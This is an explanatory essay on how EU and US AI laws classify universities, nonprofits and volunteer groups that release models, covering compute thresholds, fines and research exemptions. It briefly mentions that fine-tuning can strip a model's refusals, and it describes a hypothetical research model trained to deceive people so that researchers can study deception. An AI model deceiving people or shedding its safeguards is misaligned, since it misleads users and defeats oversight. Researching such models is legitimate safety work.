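# How AI Laws Classify Nonprofit, Academic and Community Model Developers, and What This Does to Safety Duties

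## Noncommercial AI developers and how laws assign safety duties

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) define categories such as "provider", "deployer" and "large frontier developer", and list the safety duties of each. Legislators wrote most of these categories with companies and their products in mind. But universities, public laboratories, charities, volunteer groups and individuals also build or modify AI models, though selling them is not their main purpose. The categories often fit these noncommercial developers badly, so some may face duties designed for a large company and others may escape duties that the risks of their models would justify.

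### Who the developers are

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The largest model in its Olmo 3 family has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that producing it took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs), which would cost $2.75 million at two dollars per GPU-hour. That sum excludes salaries and most of the research that came before the final recipe. Companies pay for some of Ai2's other work. Google is giving it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open climate tool (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

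Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus as a public project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the launch of a publicly funded supercomputer called Alps prompted the decision to build the model, because the researchers wanted to know whether Alps could handle AI work at this scale. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, found that the model passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still hold it back.

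EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted a public replica of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes an organisation that consisted entirely of a chat server, which anyone could join, with no formal membership or pay. The group nonetheless trained a 20-billion-parameter model on GPUs that the cloud company CoreWeave provided (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022).

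BigScience was a much larger research collaboration. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed directly to something it released. Its main product was a language model with 176 billion parameters, trained on a French public supercomputer under a government grant. *BLOOM* (2022) names the company Hugging Face and the French language-technology research community as founding members, so even this project was not purely noncommercial.

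An individual can take part with far fewer resources by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. A hobbyist might do this with ten million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) on a single rented GPU.

Few of these developers paid a market price for their computing, because a state, a cloud company or a public supercomputing centre supplied it. A law that uses income to measure the scale of a developer's work could therefore underestimate that scale.

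### Models, systems and open release

A model is the trained network, meaning its parameters (also called weights) and the code that runs them. A system is what people use: a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps access to other software. A model's developer may never operate a system, as when a university publishes a model and a hospital that had no part in training it operates a system built on it. The EU AI Act treats models and systems separately, so it matters which one a developer has released.

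Developers usually pretrain a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it to shape how it responds. Fine-tuning can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but further fine-tuning can undo this, and anyone who has the weights can attempt it.

"Open" covers several kinds of release. The developer of an open-weight model lets people download the weights but may reveal almost nothing about the training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) observes that most supposedly open models are of this kind. The Apertus and Olmo 3 models are fully open: their developers also published the code, intermediate versions, and the training data or the means to reconstruct it. This helps outsiders audit a model and trace its faults. But publishing the weights creates a safety problem, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with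 them.

### Training compute

Several laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, as a stand-in for how capable and therefore how dangerous a model may be. A simple approximation gives the figure for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The model performs about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

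Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the shortcut gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10^24 from a more detailed count. The shortcut is about 7% low, partly because it omits operations such as those that relate the tokens in a passage to one another.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, belongs to its most capable class ("systemic-risk" models) when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Apertus, a public university project, used about two thirds of that amount. A model of the same size would exceed the threshold after training on roughly 24 trillion tokens, so such a project could already come under the strictest EU duties. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, used about 1.1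 × 10^24 operations, or about a ninth of the threshold.

A hobbyist who fine-tunes all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens uses about 4.8 × 10^17 operations. Pretraining the smaller Apertus model, which is the same size, took about 1.5 million times as many. Yet the hobbyist's fine-tuning may remove the model's refusals. Compute is a poor measure of what it takes to remove a safeguard, though it is a fair measure of what it takes to create a capability.

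### What safety duties require and what triggers them

A safety duty is a legal obligation to find, reduce or report harm that an AI model or system might cause. The common ones are risk assessment, testing, documentation, security against theft or tampering, and reporting serious incidents.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives an idea of the work involved. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes through the code measure by measure. Signatories keep every version of a model's documentation for ten years after release. For systemic-risk models, they also write a risk-management framework and review it at least once a year, run state-of-the-art evaluations, and give independent evaluators free access. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, they must withhold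 or restrict the model.

A company can assign staff to these duties, but even the record-keeping would be awkward for an organisation like the EleutherAI of 2022. Phang and colleagues listed among EleutherAI's weaknesses that volunteers drifted away from projects or failed to deliver, and a group without formal members has nobody who is clearly answerable for the records in year nine. This difficulty comes from the developer's legal form and has little to do with how dangerous the model is. An exemption for open-source models may spare such a group much of the paperwork.

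Laws decide who owes these duties by looking at what the actor does, what the model is, or who the actor is.

The EU AI Act looks first at what an actor does. Broadly, anyone who develops a model or system and supplies it under their own name is a "provider", whether or not they charge for it. The Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the compute used to train the model. Recent US state laws also consider the developer's finances, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above a set threshold. Some EU provisions take the actor's size into account too. For example, the 2026 amendments set a lower ceiling on many fines for "small mid-cap" enterprises, which have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business.

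Most duties depend on more than one condition. A laboratory that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations meets the EU's compute threshold, but its duties also depend on whether it has supplied the model to anyone and for what purpose. A noncommercial developer can therefore fall outside a law for different reasons, and some of those reasons are more relevant to risk than others. For example, keeping a model inside the laboratory limits who can misuse it in a way that having no revenue does not.

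### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act is the most elaborate of these laws. It bans a short list of practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 50 adds transparency duties, such as marking synthetic content. A separate chapter sets duties for general-purpose models, with further duties for systemic-risk models. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, enforces that chapter.

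The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. An amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months and the Annex I duties by a year. According to the amending act, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament had approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

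| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, scope and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
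| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The amended Article 113 sets the new high-risk dates, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same dates in its timetable, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

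The delay helps only some noncommercial developers. A university that builds a system to score applicants gains time until December 2027, because this is a high-risk use in education. The amendments did not change when the chapter on general-purpose models applies, so a university that releases a general-purpose language model gets no extra time. If the makers of Apertus count as providers, their duties began when they released it in September 2025.

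### Who ought to carry a duty

The standard used here to judge how well a category fits comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise the sum of the harm that accidents do and the expense of preventing them. Responsibility should therefore generally rest with the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can reduce the risk at least cost.

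In a hypothetical case, filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. The developer could do this once for $50,000, a tenth of the harm prevented. If the duty fell instead on the 200 organisations that build on the model, each would have to add its own filter for $5,000, and the same total effect would cost $1 million, twice the harm prevented.

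The answer is the opposite for other duties, such as monitoring. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot monitor how strangers use them, while a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse fairly cheaply. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a university should carry all the safety duties together, because it may be the cheapest avoider for testing before release but poorly placed to monitor use afterwards.

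EU legislators reasoned similarly when they drafted the new ban on systems that produce intimate images without consent. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could track misuse. When someone gets around the safeguards, it calls for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and it specifically mentions open-source releases. Users who deliberately generate the material break the law themselves.

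Calabresi's standard compares parties who could prevent the same harm, and it does not automatically excuse those that are poor or well-meaning. A charity may be the cheapest avoider of a risk that its own model creates. But the standard includes every cost of a precaution, so if a documentation duty leads a laboratory to abandon a useful model, the lost research counts as a cost of that duty.

Comparing expected harm with compliance costs is difficult because nobody has reliable figures for the expected harm of most AI models, and estimates of compliance costs are hardly better. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more modest test based on who is best placed to weigh the harm against the cost of prevention and to act on the result. This test is easier to apply to AI because the people who trained a model know what went into it and can change it before release.

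A legal category can cover too few developers, or it can cover too many and burden those who pose little risk. Suppose a law required a full risk-management framework from anyone who publishes a language model. It would apply to Ai2 for the five small models that *Introducing Olmicro* presented in November 2026 as material for studying how language models learn. The smallest has 275 million parameters. Ai2 would have to pay for evaluations of catastrophic risks that these models are far too weak to pose.

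A law's category of regulated developers is too narrow when it leaves out developers who pose much risk. Suppose a law bound only developers with large revenues, and a charity used a donated supercomputer to train a model as capable as the best commercial ones. The charity would have no safety duties under that law, although its model would be just as dangerous as a company's and it could test the model just as easily. No charity has yet trained such a model, but BigScience did train its model on a donated supercomputer in 2022.

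Moving a threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. A higher revenue threshold would exempt more harmless firms but also more dangerous ones. The charity would stay outside the law at any revenue threshold, so legislators would need a different trigger to cover it.

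## When a university or nonprofit is a "provider" under EU law

A university or charity can be a provider under the AI Act even if it gives its work away. Its status usually depends on how it supplied the work. It becomes a provider if it builds an AI system and runs it for its own purposes, even if those purposes are not commercial. If it publishes a model for others to download, it becomes a provider only when it does so "in the course of a commercial activity", and lawyers disagree about what that phrase covers.

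### The definitions, element by element

Article 3 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the roles. A provider is a person or organization that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark.

Almost anyone can be a provider. The definition covers natural and legal persons, public authorities, agencies and any "other body", so a doctoral student can be a provider, just as a company can. The Act does not define "other body". The term might include a group with no legal existence, such as EleutherAI when it was only a chat server, but an authority would have trouble collecting a fine from such a group.

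The name under which a model is released can matter more than who trained it. If a charity pays a contractor to build a model and publishes it under the charity's name, the charity is the provider. Likewise, a company is the provider of a model that it commissions from a university laboratory and publishes as its own.

Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the developer's own use. Putting into service does not require commercial activity, but it applies only to systems. A university can therefore become the provider of a chatbot without any commercial activity, but of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market.

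Under Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, however, a developer who builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. This does not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a service for third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. Recitals help courts interpret the articles, but they are not binding.

The definitions of both "provider" and "making available" cover systems supplied "free of charge", so a company can't escape the Act by giving away a chatbot to attract customers for something else. But a free release counts only if it takes place in the course of a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model's weights is not covered merely because the definitions include free releases.

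The AI Act applies to providers even if they are based outside the EU (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This matters to Ai2 in Seattle and the Swiss universities behind Apertus because people in the EU can download their models from public repositories.

A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Without that exception, a person who planned a holiday with a chatbot would be a deployer, because the definition of "deployer" has no commercial condition. Providers have no equivalent exception, but the commercial condition has much the same effect for people who publish things, since a hobbyist's single upload is unlikely to be commercial. Another reason to treat the two roles differently is that a published system can harm strangers whatever its author's motives,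 whereas private use mostly affects the user.

Read literally, the Act still makes a hobbyist a provider if they write a home assistant and put it into service for their own use. This has little practical effect, because the Act imposes few duties on providers of systems that are neither banned nor high-risk. Under Recital 109, people who develop general-purpose models for non-professional purposes need not comply with the duties for those models, though they are encouraged to do so voluntarily.

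### What makes a supply "commercial"

The AI Act does not define "commercial activity". The phrase comes from EU product law, which covers goods such as toys and machines, and the standard guidance on that law is the European Commission's *‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). Under the guide's test, as summarised by Wernick and Meding (2026) in *Position*, a supply is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case, looking at how regular the supplies are, what is supplied, what kind of producer made it and what the supplier intends. A nonprofit may meet this test, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count as commercial.

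These criteria work well enough for goods. They distinguish a charity that sells home-made toys at a yearly fair, which is an occasional supplier, from one with a chain of toy shops. They are harder to apply to models. Someone who uploads one model has arguably made a single supply, but a million people may download it, and the criteria leave it unclear whether uploads or downloads count towards regularity. The guide is also not binding, and there is no case law on how the phrase applies to AI research.

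On a narrow reading, the definition of "provider" does not cover a university that publishes a model as part of its research. The legislators added "commercial activity" to a definition that already included free supplies, so the phrase must exclude something, and scientific publishing is an obvious candidate. Researchers release models so that others can check and extend their results, and usually earn nothing from it. Product law is also meant for finished products, and research outputs are often unfinished. Because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, a court might resolve any doubt in the researchers' favour.

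Wernick and Meding raise most of these points to answer them. They argue that "commercial activity" is a very broad term that includes professional activity, which would cover almost any university that publishes a general-purpose model. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

They argue from the Act's purpose. EU product law typically covers health and safety, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which they think calls for a broader meaning. Their argument is fair as a claim about what the law ought to cover, since a university's model can be as discriminatory as a company's. But most harm to rights comes from using a system on people, for example to rank job applicants, and the Act already regulates whoever puts such a system into service or deploys it, whether or not the activity is commercial.

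Wernick and Meding also support their view by pointing out that the definitions name public authorities and that many high-risk uses are in government. They say the Act would lose its purpose if it left out public bodies because they operate noncommercially. But a narrow reading of "commercial activity" would not leave these bodies out. A police force that builds a system for its own officers puts it into service, and so does a ministry that supplies one directly to another agency. Public bodies can also act commercially, as when a university sells software. The reference to public authorities therefore makes sense on either reading.

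The Act has no exception for non-professional providers. Wernick and Meding take this as a sign that it is meant to cover all kinds of professional activity. But the omission can just as well suggest that it isn't, because legislators had no need for a second exception if the commercial condition already keeps hobbyists out of the market rules.

Wernick and Meding reply that it may be impossible to say when an AI system is finished, because the Act's definition allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment. This is unconvincing for published weights, which stay the same until someone changes them. But that does little to support the narrow reading, because Apertus has a name, documentation and millions of downloads, and most people would call it finished. Wernick and Meding also reply that the Act protects the freedom of science through research exemptions, and that these do not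 cover publishing a model. Even if they are right about the exemptions, it does not follow that publishing is commercial.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, take a position between these two. They describe "placing on the market" as making something available commercially for the first time, but they also hold that a research institution must comply if it releases a model as a finished product. They call the distinction between commercial and noncommercial research outdated because modern AI research is so collaborative. They may well be right, but the 2026 amendments left the distinction in Article 3.

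The narrow reading fits the text better, at least for an isolated release by someone with no business purpose. It doesn't exempt every nonprofit, because the Blue Guide accepts that nonprofits sometimes act commercially. The dispute matters far more for general-purpose models than for systems, because a developer can become a provider without commercial activity only by putting something into service, and the definition applies that route only to systems.

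### Four cases

Suppose a doctoral student publishes one general-purpose language model alongside a conference paper. The student is probably not a provider under the Blue Guide's criteria, which look for regular supply, a business context and an intention to trade, but probably is one under Wernick and Meding's reading, because doctoral research is a professional activity.

The name on the model also matters. If the student publishes it from a personal account, the only possible provider is the student, as a natural person. If it appears on the university's account and under its name, the possible provider is the university, and the supply looks less occasional because a large university may publish hundreds of models a year.

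Many student projects don't raise this problem, because a model that only recognises birdsong, for example, is not general-purpose, and the Act's other provider duties apply to systems. Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers might limit their exposure by publishing only the model, since adding a user interface, such as a web demonstration, can turn it into a system. This incentive is strange from a safety point of view, because a student can switch off a demonstration that causes trouble but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

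Ai2, a nonprofit, regularly releases new families of models under its own name. It has professional staff, and companies pay for some of its other work. Its public-interest mission weighs against treating its releases as commercial activity, but they are hard to call occasional, and its dealings with companies also point towards commercial activity. Ai2 would therefore be wise to assume that it is a provider, though its open licences may reduce its duties.

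A volunteer group with the same release schedule but no paying partners would have a better argument that it is outside the Act. Regular releases suggest that an organisation can cope with compliance, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A foundation that released one extremely capable model and then closed would look less regular than Ai2 does when it publishes a series of tiny models for teaching.

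Suppose a university builds a chatbot that answers students' questions about courses, and runs it under the university's name. The university is the provider because it has put the system into service for its own use, and it is also the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. This is true whether or not the activity is commercial. If the chatbot runs on a company's model, the company remains the provider of the model and the university is the provider of the system. If the university instead buys a finished chatbot that carries the seller's name, it is only a deployer.

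The university's duties for this chatbot are modest. It must make sure students know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and under the amended Article 4 it must take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. If it later let the chatbot rank applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties from December 2027. If the university had trained the underlying general-purpose model itself, it might also become the provider of that model under Recital 97, since the chatbot serves students and could affect their rights. This is sensible on the whole, because the university controls the chatbot, can see how it behaves and can turn it off.

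Wernick and Meding list BLOOM among the models that might count as general-purpose. A state funder, a public computing centre, the company Hugging Face and hundreds of researchers and volunteers shared the work. They released the model under the name BigScience, which described itself as an open research workshop and was never incorporated.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have a rule for deciding who is the provider of a model developed in a joint project. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider is usually whoever coordinated the work, or else the consortium as a whole, depending on the contracts and on what happened in practice.

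The only plausible providers are BigScience and Hugging Face. The funder and the computing centre supplied resources for research, which is different from ordering a model and releasing it under one's own name. The individual volunteers each built a small part and published nothing as their own.

If a workshop can be an "other body", BigScience fits the definition best because its name is on the model. But BigScience ended in 2022 and has no staff to write the documentation and no money to pay a fine. Hugging Face could do both, so it is the more practical answer if it was the coordinator. It would also find it hard to deny that it acts in a business context, since it earns its revenue from hosting and supporting AI models. However, it would then be responsible for the work of hundreds of people it did not employ.

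Because BLOOM was on the market before August 2025, any provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. By then, that provider would have to document a training run that finished five years earlier. The people running the project in 2022 could have done this easily. A new collaboration can avoid the problem by naming a responsible coordinator in writing before it starts training.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that the Act assumes a largely linear chain from model provider to system provider to deployer, while real development is more like a network. Michèle Finck, in a 2026 commentary on the Act cited by Wernick and Meding, finds the commercial condition difficult to assess when a project's partners are of very different kinds. For example, choosing Hugging Face as BLOOM's provider would probably make the release commercial, and choosing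 BigScience might not, although the model and its risks are the same.

### Fines and relief for small enterprises

The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a foundation with an annual budget of €4 million, treated here as its turnover, 3% is only €120,000, so the maximum is €15 million, nearly four times its annual budget. The 3% figure sets the maximum only for providers with turnover above €500 million. Every other provider, whether a company or a student, faces the same €15 million maximum.

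Fines for most other breaches come under Article 99, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* prints with the 2026 changes. Article 99 also sets fixed sums and percentages. The higher of the two normally applies to an undertaking (roughly, an organisation engaged in economic activity), but the lower applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The table shows what this would mean for the same foundation.

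| Breach | Ceiling without SME relief | Ceiling with SME relief |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million | €280,000 (7%) |
| High-risk and transparency duties | €15 million | €120,000 (3%) |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | €40,000 (1%) |
| General-purpose model duties (Article 101) | €15 million | €15 million (no relief) |

Small mid-cap enterprises get the lower ceiling for the table's second and third rows, but not for banned practices. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 101, which still has no relief for enterprises of any size.

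Probably few universities could claim even the relief in Article 99. The amended Act takes its definition of an SME from a 2003 Commission recommendation. An SME must have fewer than 250 staff, which rules out most universities, and stay below financial limits. The recommendation also generally excludes enterprises in which public bodies control 25% or more of the capital or votes. The Act cites only the recommendation's article on size limits, but its preamble refers to the definition in the recommendation's annex, so the rule on public control probably applies too.

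A small private foundation has a better chance of qualifying as an SME. Under the recommendation, any entity engaged in an economic activity is an enterprise, whatever its legal form, so a foundation that sells services could qualify. One funded entirely by donations might not be an enterprise, and would then face the full fixed sum. If an authority accuses a foundation of unlawfully placing a system on the market, the foundation would want to argue both that it is too uncommercial to be a provider and that it is commercial enough to be an SME. The two tests differ, but evidence for one argument will tend to weaken the other.

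Article 99 lets each member state decide how far authorities may fine public bodies established there, so a state could exempt its public universities entirely while private ones remained liable. Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, gives member states no such power, and the Commission imposes those fines itself. The law firm CMS reads the two articles as independent, so a provider whose general-purpose system is also high-risk could receive both kinds of fine. CMS also notes that fines on the EU's own institutions for banned practices are capped at €1.5 million, a tenth of what the foundation could face over a general-purpose model's paperwork.

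Actual fines would almost certainly be much smaller. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider proportionality and the seriousness of the breach. Under Article 99, authorities also consider the offender's size and turnover. Wernick and Meding think research organisations are unlikely to be an enforcement priority. Still, a university's lawyers have to advise on the maximum fine as well as the likely one, and for general-purpose models the maximum is the same for a charity as for a company a hundred times its size.

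Wernick and Meding want research institutions to have the privileges that the Act gives SMEs and start-ups. The provisions they list mainly simplify documentation and give access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under an authority's supervision. These would help a university that builds high-risk systems, but they would not lower the €15 million ceiling on fines for a university that publishes a general-purpose model. Legislators would have to amend Article 101 to lower it, because extending the SME relief in Article 99 would not affect that ceiling.

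## The EU exemption for scientific research

A university that meets the definition of a provider may still have no duties under the AI Act, because the Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts a system or model developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts work on any system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Both exemptions suit a model that stays in the laboratory, but academics usually publish their models, and neither exemption clearly covers publication.

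The mismatch may come from how legislators wrote the Act. According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission did not assess the law's effect on academic research when it proposed it in 2021, and critics complained that early drafts had no research exemption. Legislators added the exemptions later.

### What the provisions cover

The research exemption applies to AI systems and models according to their purpose. It covers those "specifically developed and put into service" solely for science, along with their output, according to the text reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

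The pre-market exemption covers any research, testing or development done before a system goes on the market, including a company's work on a future product. The developer must still obey other EU law, such as the rules on personal data. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

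A group that is still training a model needs only the pre-market exemption and does not have to prove why it is training the model. Once the group starts using the finished tool, it needs the research exemption, because it has put a system into service.

The definition of a general-purpose model and three recitals also bear on research:

| Provision | What it protects | Where protection stops | Binding? |
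|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models built and used only for scientific research | Any other purpose; possibly publication | Yes |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development | Placing on the market, putting into service, real-world testing | Yes |
| Article 3(63) | General-purpose models used for research, development or prototyping | Placing on the market | Yes |
| Recital 25 | Explains both exemptions and applies the second to product-oriented research | As in the two articles | No |
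| Recital 97 | Systemic-risk models used only for research, development and prototyping | Placing on the market | No |
| Recital 109 | People who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research | No limit stated | No |

The broadest exemption is in Recital 109, which would free people who develop or use models for scientific research from the provider duties for general-purpose models, even if research is not their only purpose. If the recital were an article, a university could publish a language model as research with little risk of being subject to those duties. But *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the recital cannot widen Article 2(6), because under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice a recital cannot override an act's own provisions.

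Recital 109 may still help where an article is unclear, as Article 2(6) is about models. That article refers to models "put into service", although the Act defines putting into service only for systems. A court would have to decide what the phrase means for a model, and could reasonably look to the recital.

### What "sole purpose" requires

Suppose a university group trains a small language model to deceive people so it can study whether further training removes this behavior. Researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms". The group runs the model on its own servers and gives nobody else access. The pre-market exemption covers the training, and the research exemption covers the later experiments. This is sensible, because a model that outsiders cannot reach can do them little harm.

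The exemption has no upper limit on capability. A public laboratory could train a model with far more than 10^25 operations, use it only for science, and have no duty under the Act to protect the weights from theft. Theft may be the main danger with a model that capable, and the laboratory is best placed to prevent it.

The exemption applies only if a system is both developed and put into service solely for research. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) illustrates this with medical examples. If a university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for research, the system is exempt. If a hospital's research unit builds a system and then uses it in routine care, it is not exempt. If a university buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research, the system is still not exempt, because the company did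 not build it for research. Recital 25 (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act) supports this last result, since it keeps other systems that researchers may use in their work subject to the Act.

The exemption is harder to apply when developers change their plans. In one of the examples, developers begin a melanoma detector for hospitals but finish it purely as a research tool. Read literally, the exemption does not cover the tool, but Meszaros and colleagues think excluding it would be illogical and call the case unclear. The tool is no more dangerous than one meant for research from the start. A test based on actual use would reflect the risk better and be easier to apply than one based on what a team intended years earlier.

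Many university projects also build on models that others made for general use. For example, a sociology department might use an open-weight model in a system that sorts interview transcripts. Pistillo points out that the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", so the department's system might qualify on its own even though the model inside it does not. This reading would leave the duties for the model with its publisher, who knows how it was trained, and add none for a tool used only within the department.

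### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research, and Meszaros and colleagues note that EU law has no harmonised definition of it. Recital 25 does distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented research", which gets only the pre-market exemption.

Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which similarly distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. By analogy, scientific AI research would be small, contained and not aimed at better products or greater capabilities. Work on model organisms would usually qualify, as would much interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its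 answers. Apertus would qualify less easily, because its makers trained a large model for wide use and released it to the public.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, suggests the opposite for Apertus. Its Recital 159 calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Training Apertus easily fits this reading.

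The one advantage of the comparison with chemicals is its focus on how well researchers contain what they are working on. But a tonne is easy to measure, and the AI Act has no corresponding figure. Pistillo's suggestion that scientific research could be anything that is not product-oriented also helps only a little, since the Act defines neither term.

Liane Colonna raised the problem in a 2023 study of the draft Act, asking in its title whether the exemption was a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", meaning the use of a legal gap to avoid stricter rules. Wernick and Meding draw on that study to argue that research now involves networks of partners, often including companies, so researchers can hardly foresee when their work stops being scientific. They also cite Michèle Finck's 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* for the view that the exemption is precarious in practice.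 Finck and Colonna are right about the uncertainty, but it matters less during development, because the pre-market exemption does not require anyone to separate science from commerce.

Suppose a university and a medical company build a system to read X-rays. The university wants to publish papers and the company wants a product. The research exemption doesn't apply, because the system also has a commercial purpose. The partners can still train the system and test it in the laboratory under the pre-market exemption, but they lose that exemption once they start using the finished system, even if only the university uses it and only for research. Meszaros and colleagues observe that some funders require a company partner as a condition of a grant, so the university may have had little choice about working with one.

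Commercial interest can also arise later. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model that turns out to be valuable loses its exemption retroactively. Nothing in the Act suggests that it does, and the more natural reading is that the Act starts to apply when someone sells the model or puts it to another use. But the provider may then lack records it needs, because it didn't have to keep them earlier. Bizzaro and Napolitano think that checking a trained model's compliance all the way back to its origin would be practically impossible. For a university that expects to commercialise its work, keeping basic records of data and training from the start takes little effort and makes later compliance easier to show.

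### How publication can end the exemption

Wernick and Meding presented their argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Major machine-learning conferences encourage or expect authors to publish code and models with their papers.
2. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free.
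3. The research exemption covers putting into service and does not mention release, while the pre-market exemption stops at release.
4. An academic who follows the field's normal practice can therefore lose both exemptions and take on a provider's duties.

The first premise is true only in its weaker form. Wernick and Meding cite NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, which encourages authors to publish models and code. Their conclusion describes researchers as "required" to publish, which this evidence does not support. Authors who are only encouraged to publish a model can keep it private and still present the paper, although other researchers will then find it harder to check the results. Authors can't ignore the Act either, because ICML's research ethics rules require compliance with it.

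The second premise depends on whether the upload is a "commercial activity". The narrow reading of that term fits the text better for an isolated academic release. Under that reading the upload is not a commercial activity, so the second premise is false and the argument fails.

The third premise is correct about the text, but Wernick and Meding infer too much from it. They read the research exemption as covering only the act of putting into service, and therefore not release. But under Article 2(6), the Act "does not apply" to certain systems and models, so the exemption covers those rather than acts. If a model is outside the Act because people built it and use it only for research, sharing it with other researchers does not obviously bring it back in. Meszaros and colleagues appear to agree, since they treat a system placed on the market solely for research as exempt.

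Philipp Hacker and colleagues gave a better reason to doubt that published models are exempt. In a 2023 paper that Pistillo quotes, they argued that a public release probably does not have research as its "sole purpose". This is persuasive for a useful chatbot model under a licence that allows any use, because its developers have invited people to use it for other things, but less so for a model organism whose documentation describes it as a flawed specimen for study. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the one its provider gives in the instructions and other materials, so the provider's description of a release could well matter.

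#### A checkpoint and a web demonstration

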